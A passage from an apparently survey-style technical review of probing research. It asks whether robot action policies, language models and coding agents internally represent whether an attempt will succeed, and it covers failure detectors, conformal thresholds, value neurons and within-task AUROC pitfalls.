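| STAC (agreement between successive plans) | – | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 | – |

The per-step network leads the distance method by 4 points on average, but almost all of this lead comes from SimplerEnv. On the three LIBERO columns, the average lead is about 1 point. Results also varied a lot depending on which tasks were withheld, with standard deviations of 5 to 12 points for the per-step network in simulation. Methods that only compare planned actions did best on two of the four simulated combinations, but they need several action samples per decision, which slows the robot.

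The real-arm result is lower but in one way more informative. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each real-arm task, so a detector based only on task difficulty would score about 0.5. The per-step network reached 0.87 on new runs of familiar tasks, so it can distinguish successes from failures on the same task. It lost most of that ability on withheld tasks.

The simulated tasks had no such balance. With π0-FAST on LIBERO, the per-step detector flagged 40 percent of the failures after only one timestep, before the robot could have made much of a mistake. The detector was probably responding to the task or the starting layout.

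### A threshold that limits false alarms

A monitor needs a threshold as well as a score to raise an alarm. Gu and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, which uses the scores of past successful runs to limit how often the monitor raises an alarm on a new successful run.

The simplest version uses one fixed threshold. For example, a user might have 19 successful calibration runs and accept false alarms in 10 percent of successful runs. The user takes the highest score from each run, sorts the 19 scores from lowest to highest, and sets the threshold at the 18th. If a new successful run comes from the same source, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top two places, which happens 10 percent of the time.

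SAFE uses a threshold that changes during the run,

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful calibration runs at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. The margin is wide enough that a new successful run should stay below the threshold throughout with probability $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted false-alarm rate.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that the new run and the calibration runs could have come in any order without changing their joint probability. A new task breaks this assumption. When the researchers calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on withheld ones, successful runs raised more alarms than the limit allowed on three of five benchmarks.

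Even where it holds, the guarantee doesn't limit how many failures the monitor misses or give the probability that an alarm is correct. Suppose a robot fails in 100 of 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags 60 of those failures and 10 percent of the 900 successes. It misses 40 failures, and only 60 of its 150 alarms are correct.

### Is the detector reading unfamiliarity?

A policy is more likely to fail in situations unlike its training data, so a detector could do well by measuring how unusual the hidden state is. SAFE's distance baseline doesn't fully test this because it also uses examples of failure, subtracting the distance to stored failures from the distance to stored successes. Its good results show that a simple comparison with past runs does nearly as well as a trained network, but they don't show whether the baseline detects failure or unfamiliarity.

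Tests in changed scenes give better evidence. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE with clutter, new objects, altered starting positions and reworded instructions. It reports F1 averaged over a range of thresholds. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. For π0 on a real arm, SAFE scored 0.41, while raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. For π0-FAST, the figures were 0.75 and 0.77.

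SAFE's poor result also counts against the simplest version of the unfamiliarity explanation. If every unusual scene had triggered an alarm, SAFE would have scored close to 0.73 with π0. It scored 0.41, so it must have missed a large share of the failures. Adding altered scenes and instructions to both training and calibration raised the score to 0.54, still below the score for constant alarms. With π0-FAST, the same change raised it to 0.81.

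*VLA-FAIL* approaches the question from the other side, since it detects failures without having seen any. One of its two scores measures unfamiliarity directly. The researchers run the policy over its own fine-tuning data and record the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the last-layer features. During a run, the score for features $f$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance,

$$d^2 = (f-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f-\mu),$$

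which counts a deviation as larger if the features rarely vary in that direction. They calculate it separately for each position in the planned chunk and keep the largest value. Flow-matching policies start from random noise, which would change the features even in an unchanged scene, so the researchers use the same noise every time.

The other score measures how much the robot keeps changing its plan. If a policy plans ten movements and carries out five, the remaining five overlap with the start of its next plan. The score is the average gap between the two versions of the hand's path, adjusted for speed and smoothed over time. The monitor raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold.

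*VLA-FAIL* reports results for two policies, X-VLA and π0.5, on six real-world tasks with roughly 80 runs each. It measures accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores the share of runs that fail. Averaged over tasks, feature distance scored 0.91 for X-VLA and 0.72 for π0.5, plan consistency scored about 0.94 and 0.83, and combining the two scored 0.94 and 0.77. The combination was no more accurate on average than plan consistency alone, though it helped on some tasks where plan consistency was weak, such as X-VLA's drawer task.

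Feature distance tended to raise alarms earlier. On a stacking task with π0.5, both scores had an accuracy of 0.95, but feature distance did slightly better on lateness, with 0.10 against 0.12. Lateness is measured from the start of the attempt, and a missed failure counts as detected at the end. This measure doesn't show how much warning came before the mistake, because the researchers didn't label when mistakes happened.

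Neither score contains any information about what failure looks like, so a detector's accuracy alone is weak evidence that a policy represents failure. The method's researchers warn that it can miss a policy that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, which would include a robot that smoothly opens the wrong drawer. The method also needs fine-tuning data to define what is familiar. On a completely new task, successful runs may look unusual too, so the two explanations are easiest to tell apart on new tasks.

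### Training on the moments before failure

SAFE gives each run a single label, which makes this harder to study because the label covers ordinary steps as well as the mistake and its aftermath. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that such labels mark many normal actions as failures. For example, a robot may grasp a carrot correctly and fail only when it tries to put the carrot in a bowl, but the grasp is labelled a failure too.

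The alternative requires only that a failed run's highest score exceed a successful run's highest score. A second training term finds the sharpest rise in a failed run's score and pushes the average score after it above the average before it. The detector improved balanced accuracy by up to 11.7 points over the best earlier classifier and raised alarms near the moments annotators had marked. It was 13.1 points more accurate than an external vision-language monitor and ran at over 2,000 times its speed.

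In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about labels. Their detector, VLA-TuG, treats every step up to the mistake as a failure and ignores later steps. They reason that training a probe on hidden states from after a mistake helps it recognize a failed run but not predict one.

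The disagreement comes partly from different goals. If the detector is meant to mark when something goes wrong, the early steps of a failed run are wrongly labelled as failures. If it is meant to forecast the outcome, the label is right, but recognising difficult tasks from the first frame also raises the probe's score.

VLA-TuG reads states from the vision-language part of the policy, averaging separately over the two camera views and the instruction. A recurrent network takes these averages and has two outputs, one for the failure score and one for the type of failure. Gemini labelled the time and type of each failure from video.

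Podolinsky and colleagues count a failure as detected only if the alarm comes at or before the labelled mistake. They average this early detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 percent, so random alarms at the start of runs would score 20 percent. The table shows results for the policy GR00T-N1.7. Every method reads the same hidden states. The first four columns come from the simulator LIBERO-X. "New combinations" pair familiar skills, objects and places in new ways.

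| Method | Familiar skills | New tasks | New combinations | New skills | New tasks, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-TuG | 67.8 | 40.2 | 47.0 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 62.5 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 30.1 | 25.1 |
| SAFE, per-step network | 56.8 | 42.3 | 46.2 | 23.5 | 20.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 71.2 | 30.6 | 22.3 | 15.9 | 19.6 |

The distance method, which like SAFE's baseline compares each state with both past failures and past successes, was best on familiar skills but worse than guessing on new ones. VLA-TuG also lost much of its accuracy on new skills, but stayed well above guessing. This is the best evidence here that a probe can learn something about impending failure beyond resemblance to earlier runs, though some of what it learned may be task difficulty. On the real arm, no method did much better than guessing.

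The choice of labels mattered most for new skills. Training the same network on SAFE's whole-run labels lowered its score on new skills from 39.0 to 21.6. For π0.5 on LIBERO-10, a smaller set of tasks, the differences were within the variation between splits.

The results don't show how many seconds of warning the detectors give, because an alarm just before the mistake counts the same as one much earlier. The labelled times of the mistakes are also uncertain. Moving them one or two seconds later didn't change VLA-TuG's rank in LIBERO-X, but on the real arm, a one-second shift put SAFE's recurrent network ahead of it.

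VLA-TuG can sometimes name the kind of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object. At its own first alarm, it picked the right one of seven categories 20 to 26 percent of the time on new LIBERO-X tasks, compared with 14 percent for guessing. These figures give each category equal weight. The right category was among its top three 56 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for guessing. Its predictions might help choose between a retry and a stop, but they would often be wrong. The paper also demonstrates a robot recovering after an alarm, but doesn't measure how often this works.

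Their calibration method addresses the missing half of SAFE's guarantee. It searches for a threshold that limits false alarms and also catches a minimum share of failures in time, and it returns none if the calibration data can't support both. With false alarms capped at 20 percent and a requirement to catch at least 35 percent of failures in time, it found a threshold in seven of 14 experiments. On familiar tasks, both requirements were met in all seven. On new tasks, the false-alarm requirement was met in five of the seven and the detection requirement in four.

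With SAFE's type of threshold, the false alarm rate on new tasks averaged 31 percent and stayed under 20 percent in only three of the 14 experiments. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, which set no threshold in half of the experiments and used more cautious thresholds in the rest. But setting no threshold is still useful, because it warns the user before the robot starts work.

### Which features change what the robot does

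All of these detectors show what a probe can extract from a policy, but not whether the policy uses it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five vision-language-action models. In each, a linear probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99 percent accuracy. Yet one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, still succeeded in 96 percent of runs on one set of tasks when the instruction was blank, because the scene alone made the task clear. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

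To find out what does control movement, they recorded π0.5's hidden states during one task and inserted them into its movement-generating layers during another. In simulation, the model's actions matched the recorded task more closely than the requested one 99.6 percent of the time. In tests on a real arm, the researchers moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 cm before inserting the states. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, and if nothing was there, the gripper closed on empty space. Without the inserted states, the policy reached for the object in its new place. So these layers seem to encode a path to particular coordinates more than a general representation of the task.

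The researchers also removed individual features found with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that re-express a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Depending on the model, removing one feature had no effect in 28 to 92 percent of the concept-task combinations they tested. But in most of π0.5's movement-generating layers, at least 40 percent of removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. These features clearly matter for moving the arm, but this doesn't show that they represent success. The study didn't look for a feature that encodes whether an attempt is failing.

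SAFE and VLA-FAIL take their readings at the end of the part of π0 and π0.5 that generates movement, so their scores may largely reflect what the arm is about to do. This would fit the failures they detect most easily, such as shaking, freezing and repeated changes of plan.

In two of Gu and colleagues' simulated examples, OpenVLA and π0 missed the object and went on to the placing movement with an empty gripper instead of going back for it. SAFE's recurrent detector raised an alarm in both runs, on tasks it hadn't trained on. The policies' hidden states contained enough information to distinguish these runs from successful ones.

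## Do language models represent whether an answer will be right?

Researchers have studied this question in language models for longer than in robots. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that a language model can estimate the probability that its own answer is correct. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained classifiers on activations to detect false statements, and Burns and colleagues (2023) used unlabeled data to find directions in the activations that separate true statements from false ones. Orgad and colleagues (2025) reported that hidden states sometimes encode the correct answer while the model writes a wrong one. Afzal and colleagues (2025) used probes to predict whether a chain of thought would succeed, and Zhang and colleagues (2025) used probes to judge whether the intermediate answers in a chain of thought were correct.

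People often take such results to mean that models contain information their answers don't reveal. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) tested how much of this information is hidden. Small models were asked whether a conclusion followed from some premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did, and each of the others had a single edit that made it invalid. The smallest model answered yes every time, so its accuracy was 50 percent, but a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964.

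The model's output probabilities contained most of the same information. The gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887. "Yes" always scored higher, but by more when the conclusion was valid, and requiring a larger gap before counting the answer as "yes" raised accuracy to 81 percent. In a model about 13 times larger, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the output scores, so reading the hidden states added almost nothing. Some of the smallest model's probe score came from the wording of the conclusions, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the researchers removed the premises.

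### Before the first word of an answer

Forecasting whether one's own answer will be right is different from judging a conclusion someone else has written. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from the benchmark LiveCodeBench. The model's first program passed the tests on about 40 percent of them. A linear probe predicted whether the program would pass from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On held-out tasks, the probe's AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a predictor that used only prompt length. It was still 0.842 after Di Cicco subtracted from each of the hidden state's 2,560 values the part that a linear fit to prompt length could explain.

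But length is a poor measure of difficulty, and Di Cicco didn't compare the probe with the tasks' easy, medium and hard labels. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger baseline on the same benchmark, a classifier given only which words the prompt contains. Its AUROC for predicting whether any of five programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would pass was 0.86, compared with 0.91 for a linear probe on the hidden state. So the wording of the task may account for most of the probe's accuracy. When Villuri and colleagues had models write conclusions to logic problems, four simple measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every pre-answer probe in transfer tests.

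A model computes the same hidden state each time it reads the same prompt, so any probe at this position gives every attempt at a task the same score. At best, the probe can estimate how often this model succeeds at the task, but not which attempts will succeed.

The success rate a probe estimates can be specific to the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' results. Linear probes predicted human difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of this gap may come from noise, since they estimated the success rates of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, from five answers per question. But a probe trained on that model's own results predicted its failures better than the human difficulty scores did, so the probe wasn't just measuring what people find hard.

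GPT-OSS-20B can reason briefly or at length before answering. Switching from the low to the high setting raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 86.6 to 92.0 percent. Over three benchmarks, however, the average AUROC of the linear probes fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A nonlinear probe, which was a small neural network, reached 0.76 at the high setting. The researchers concluded that the signal was still present but had become harder to read with a linear probe. The results for each benchmark support this less well than the averages do:

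| Benchmark | Test questions | Linear probe, low setting | Linear probe, high setting | Nonlinear probe, high setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

The nonlinear probe did better only on AIME, where the model got two questions wrong at the high setting, far too few to show that a nonlinear probe recovers anything. The evidence that the linear signal weakens is better. The signal held up on MATH, but it fell from 0.79 to 0.69 on a fourth set, which has 2,975 questions. One possible reason is that when a model reasons longer, more of the outcome depends on what happens after the prompt.

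An estimate of the success rate is enough to choose between models. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained a probe for each of five models or settings and sent each question to the one with the best balance of predicted success and cost. On MATH, this routing matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting at about 70 percent lower cost. Most of the saving was available without probes, since the medium setting alone scored 91.4 percent for $11.78, compared with 91.7 percent for $10.35 with routing.

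### A few words into the reasoning

Once the model starts writing, two attempts at the same question have different hidden states, so a probe might be able to tell them apart. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) tested this on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for every token. Each question gave some facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown.

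In Kirin's earlier version of the test, the probe used the text up to the line that announces the final answer. An audit found that 56 percent of the usable responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting whether a later one would be right. The new test used only the first 48 tokens and excluded responses in which a detector found a stated answer. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote.

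Difficulty explains much of this result too. On 1,164 further questions, a baseline that combined token probabilities with facts about the question, such as the number of steps in the proof, reached 0.681, and the hidden states alone reached 0.683. Together they reached 0.734, but the improvement could be due to chance. Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't distinguish. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74 percent of 73 held-out pairs, so its scores reflected some information about the particular attempt.

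The probe may mostly be detecting how soon an answer reaches its conclusion. In 78 percent of a larger set of pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76 percent of these pairs correctly, but only 52 percent of the others. A word-based classifier that read the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe on the held-out pairs, so much of the signal was visible in the text. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the probe ranked only 53 percent of pairs correctly, which is consistent with guessing.

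Kirin also tried to use the signal to improve answers, but none of the attempts worked. These included pushing the hidden states along directions taken from probes and running more loops on questions the probe marked as hard.

### How the value probe works

Xu and colleagues investigated which parts of the hidden state contain value information. They call each number in the hidden state a neuron. Their value probe is a small neural network that takes the hidden state at one layer and outputs a prediction $V$ of the final reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

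They trained it by temporal-difference learning, in which each prediction learns from the one after it. Leaving out a discount factor that is almost exactly 1, the error at each token is

$$\delta_t = V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the text after $t$ tokens. At the end of the answer, the error is the actual reward minus the last prediction. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. For example, the prediction might rise from 0.6 to 0.7 on the last token of an answer that turns out to be wrong. The two errors are then 0.1 and −0.7. Training pulls the last prediction down towards 0, and the earlier predictions follow it down.

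Xu and colleagues chose this method because a probe fitted directly to the final outcome could rely on fixed features of the question. However, in their main tests they applied the probe at the end of the prompt, where only the question is available.

To find out how many neurons the probe needs, the researchers ranked the neurons by the total size of the weights connecting them to the probe, removed the lowest-ranked ones and measured the AUROC again. It stayed about the same even after they had removed 99 percent of the neurons. They call the remaining ones value neurons. The top 1 percent in a base model overlapped heavily with the top 1 percent in two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning probably didn't create them.

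The pruning result is not very surprising, because the prediction wasn't very accurate to begin with. Across four models and two benchmarks, value neurons had an average AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, length did better on both benchmarks. Since length alone predicts success nearly as well, a few dozen neurons might be expected to be enough. The 0.67 may also be slightly too high, since it uses the best pruning level for each case. When the researchers read the probe at the end of a finished answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

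### Neurons that track changes in expected success

Xu and colleagues trained a second probe to predict how much each paragraph of an answer changes the value, using the model's activations averaged over that paragraph. To measure the value after a paragraph, they had the model complete the answer several times from that point and took the share of correct completions. If 2 of 10 completions are correct before a paragraph and 7 of 10 are correct after it, the paragraph has raised the value by 0.5.

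As before, a small share of the neurons was enough. The researchers call them dopamine neurons, after the brain cells that signal when a reward is better or worse than expected, but say the analogy doesn't imply biological similarity. In their examples, one such neuron's activity peaks when the model finds a key step and dips when it makes a logical error. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported related signals in Llama 3 70B, but there the model was working on reinforcement-learning problems given in its prompt.

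The examples show a clearer pattern than the overall results. For paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, the rank correlation between the predicted and estimated changes was 0.28, averaged over all layers of one model. With a cutoff of 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.15.

Even a weak signal can help when it is used repeatedly. Xu and colleagues had a model write four continuations at the end of each paragraph, kept the one the dopamine probe scored highest, and repeated this until the model reached an answer. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, accuracy averaged 72.3 percent across three models. Choosing continuations at random gave 66.1 percent, and choosing them by the model's own estimate of whether each was correct gave 67.3 percent.

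The four continuations all belong to the same question, so recognising easy questions can't help the probe choose between them. The search result is therefore better evidence of information about a particular attempt than the AUROCs measured at the end of the prompt. The gain over random choice ranged from 2 to 8 points. The researchers used the best layer for each model, which could inflate the gain if they picked it on the same problems. But a probe trained on MATH500 also raised accuracy on GSM8K from 90.7 to 94.4 percent.

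### What happens when researchers silence value neurons

Xu and colleagues tested whether Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning, depends on its value neurons. They set the top 1 percent of these neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in four layers. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, which was 75.2 percent before any change. One comparison used neurons from a probe trained to predict the next token instead of reward, and another used Wanda, a method for finding the most important parts of a network.

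| Layer | Value neurons | Random neurons | Next-token neurons | Neurons chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0 | 77.0 | 76.4 | 74.8 |
| 3 | 13.6 | 73.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 |
| 4 | 29.4 | 73.8 | 77.4 | 67.0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 74.4 | 75.2 | 73.4 |
| Average | 20.3 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 65.8 |

The researchers also tested whether the damage was specific to reasoning, but only in layer 2. Accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 percent on GSM8K and from 82.2 to 66.2 percent on ARC, a set of science questions. It changed little on two tests of factual recall, rising from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one and falling from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on the other. Silencing value neurons hurt MATH500 accuracy least in layer 2, so we don't know whether silencing them in other layers would also leave factual recall mostly intact.

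Xu and colleagues describe these results as preliminary and name two possible confounds. Probes trained on different samples of answers might select different neurons. The selected neurons might also overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, so silencing them could do harm whatever they represent. In layer 2, the researchers silenced four other kinds of components known for outsized influence or activations. The largest drop on MATH500 was 9.4 points, compared with 38.2 for value neurons. This makes the second confound less likely in layer 2, but they didn't run these controls in layers 3 to 5, where silencing value neurons did more damage. Setting a neuron to zero is also a drastic change if its usual value is far from zero, and replacing it with its average value would be gentler.

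Even if further controls rule out both confounds, the damage from silencing the neurons wouldn't show that the model uses an estimate of its own success. A probe trained to predict success will pick out whatever differs between problems the model solves and problems it doesn't, which could include how clearly the model has represented the quantities in a problem. Neurons that represent those quantities would predict success because the model needs them to solve the problem. Silencing them would ruin its answers even if none of them represented the chance of success.

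The contrast with factual recall doesn't settle this either, because general damage could look specific to reasoning. A long solution gives the model more opportunities to go wrong than a short factual answer does. If the damage added a 0.3 percent chance of a fatal error at each token, a 300-token answer would avoid such an error only 41 percent of the time, while a 10-token answer would avoid it 97 percent of the time.

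Inserting activations raises the same problem as removing them. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) took hidden states from a model's written reasoning and inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Linear probes distinguished the states that led to the right answer from those that didn't, with an average AUROC of 0.84 for one model and 0.80 for another. The researchers then combined the states from each question into a direction and turned the model's state towards it. This raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 percent.

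These states both predict and cause success, but each probably contains part of the solution to a particular question. The researchers needed the correct answers to build the directions, and when they averaged the directions over all questions in a task, accuracy returned to 46 percent. Averaging should have preserved a general estimate of success better than that.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), gives some evidence that a model uses an internal estimate of whether its answer will be right. They gave Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions and let it decline to answer. They then took 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average hidden states. Adding this difference to the model's activations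 made it decline less often, and subtracting it made it decline more often.

This is the specific change in behaviour we would expect if the model uses its confidence to decide whether to answer. However, Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence as the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the direction may partly encode a tendency to decline. A similar test of value neurons would shift the estimated value up or down without harming the model's ability to solve the problem, then check whether the model rechecks its work or gives up more often.

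## Partway through a task, do language agents represent whether this attempt will succeed?

A coding agent is a language model that works on a codebase over many steps, reading files, editing them and running tests. Because it gets feedback between steps, its hidden states partway through a task might contain more information about how the attempt is going than a model's hidden states do in the first few words of an answer. Probes can often detect whether the agent's program currently works, but they have been much worse at predicting, early in a run, which attempts at the same task will succeed.

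### Reading the state of a program

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 runs by two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The tasks came from SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, two benchmarks built from real codebases, and each agent made up to ten attempts at each task. The median run had 52 steps and two edits.

After every edit, the researchers saved the program and checked whether it parsed or compiled, whether it passed the benchmark's tests, whether it failed fewer tests than at the start, and whether the agent had broken a test that used to pass. Each result served as a label until the next edit. They trained linear probes to predict the current label from the hidden state at five depths in the network, and tested them on tasks the probes hadn't seen.

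The best probes for passing the tests had an AUROC of 0.83 with Qwen and 0.73 with Laguna, on both benchmarks. The signal was strongest in the middle layers and weakest in the first. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50. Applying a probe trained on one benchmark to the other without retraining lowered its AUROC by 0.04 to 0.09. Probes for whether the program parsed did poorly on SWE-Bench-Verified, with an AUROC below 0.60, but over 92 percent of the labels there were positive, so the probes had few failures to learn from.

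Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the program's label a given number of steps later. With Laguna, the AUROC for predicting whether the program passes the tests fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the program 25 steps later on SWE-Bench-Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-Bench-Pro. It then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60, respectively, out to 50 steps. They call this predictive range the agent's "latent programming horizon", and conclude that agents represent properties of programs they haven't written yet.

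The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence about the current program. A label changes only when the agent makes an edit, and the runs averaged 3.5 edits each, so the label five steps from now is usually the same as the label now. A probe that detects only the current state would therefore predict the near future fairly well. A stricter test would use only the cases where the label changes within those five steps.

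Task difficulty is a second problem for both findings. Even when the test tasks are new, a probe can have learned what easy tasks look like. Shuffling the labels doesn't test for this either, because it also destroys the link between difficulty and outcome. A probe that recognised easy tasks would predict outcomes somewhat better than chance at any distance, which may be why the curves level off above 0.50.

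### Two tasks and twenty runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' example from section one shows how well a predictor can do using task difficulty alone. In the example, an agent solved an easy task nine times out of ten and a hard one once out of ten. Their imaginary predictor gives every attempt at the easy task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a score of 0.9.

There are ten failures and ten successes, which make 100 pairs:

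| Failed run from | Successful run from | Pairs | Credit for correct ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | Easy task | 9 × 9 = 81 | 81 |
| Easy task | Hard task | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0 |
| Easy task | Easy task | 1 × 9 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |
| Hard task | Hard task | 9 × 1 = 9 | 4.5 (ties) |

The total is 90 out of 100, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90. Within each task, every pair is tied, so the within-task AUROC is 0.50.

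The same bookkeeping works for any predictor. AUROC is an average over pairs, and each pair comes either from one task or from two different tasks. If $w$ is the share of pairs that come from one task, then

$$A_{\text{pool}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},$$

where $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC over same-task pairs and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over the rest. In the example, $w$ is 18/100, $A_{\text{within}}$ is 0.5 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, which gives 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90.

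With two tasks, $w$ is fairly large, but it shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows. If the numbers of successes and failures were the same for each of $M$ tasks, $w$ would be $1/M$. In practice it is usually smaller, because a task that the agent always solves or never solves contributes no same-task pairs. For Laguna's runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified, $w$ is 0.00068. Improving a predictor on those runs from guessing to perfection within every task, while changing nothing else, would raise its pooled AUROC by 0.00034. So pooled AUROC on a benchmark like this contains almost no direct information about whether a predictor can tell two attempts at the same task apart.

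Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then scored each real run by the failure rate of the other attempts at the same task. On 80,036 runs of another coding agent, SWE-agent, this lookup had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. Papers on failure predictors often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Outside programming, similar lookups could reach at least 0.94 in each of the four domains of a benchmark of customer-service-style tool use.

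These figures are upper limits, and a probe facing a new task has no earlier attempts to look up. A predictor that used only the task description and repository name scored just 0.60 on the SWE-agent runs. On a third collection, with tasks from ten domains, a predictor that used the benchmark's difficulty ratings and domain labels scored 0.83. Task difficulty can therefore explain a high pooled score, but each probe has to be tested to find out how much of its score difficulty does explain. However, *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports that a predictor of individual outcomes can have a high AUROC even when its estimates of task difficulty are poor.

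### Probes on the first ten turns

Silva and colleagues released their runs, which include ten attempts per task and so allow a within-task test. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues ran one on the SWE-Bench-Verified portion, using the procedure from section one to predict the final outcome from hidden states in the first ten turns.

Within tasks, the probes did barely better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.509 for Qwen and 0.513 for Laguna. The best single combination of layer and turn reached 0.551 for Qwen, and none of Laguna's differed reliably from 0.50. The probing procedure worked, since a probe given a feature that encoded the outcome scored 1.000.

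The hidden states did contain other information. Probes could predict the length of the run with an $R^2$ of up to 0.98 and identify which repository the agent was working on with an AUROC of up to 1.00. Length and repository can both help predict outcomes when runs of different tasks are pooled. For Laguna, a predictor that used three numbers about length had a pooled AUROC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than the best probe on 2,048 activations, depending on the turn. Within tasks, the length predictor's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

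This result is compatible with that of Silva and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Silva and colleagues asked whether the program passes its tests now, at every stage of the run, including after the agent has run tests and read the results. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues asked whether the final program will pass, and looked only at the first ten turns. The median run on these tasks had 55 steps for Laguna and 39 for Qwen, so after ten turns many agents had probably not made the edit that would decide the outcome. A model could accurately represent that its program is currently broken and still contain no information about whether it will fix it.

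*Claim Laundering* (2026) gives a second example of probes detecting a present fact, in this case whether an agent's last step had taken effect. On phone tasks with apps that weren't in the training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, compared with 0.59 for a text-only classifier. The probes were perfect in two text-based environments, but there the text already showed whether the step had taken effect.

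The within-task result undermines the idea that Silva and colleagues' scores show how a particular attempt is going. They report only pooled AUROC. Their data would allow a direct check of whether the probe correctly ranks two attempts at the same task, at the same step, when one has a working program and the other doesn't. Until someone runs this check, the 0.83 could partly come from recognising easy tasks and partly from recognising that the agent has already made its edits, since the programs start out failing the tests.

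The two studies hardly disagree on longer-range prediction. Silva and colleagues' pooled AUROC for Laguna on these tasks had already fallen to about 0.55 at 25 steps. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' data for Laguna are precise enough to rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but their study could easily have missed an AUROC of 0.53.

Their result has other limits. It covers two models of similar size. To save memory, they left out Laguna's runs of more than 16,000 tokens, which reduced the number of tasks with both a success and a failure from 203 to 142. The median run in Silva and colleagues' full dataset had 36,000 tokens, so the cutoff may have removed a large share of Laguna's runs, and long runs could well fail in different ways from short ones. The probes were also linear and trained on runs from all tasks together. A probe trained this way can do well mainly by recognising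 how difficult a task is, so it might miss a fainter signal about the individual attempt.

### When failing runs begin to look different

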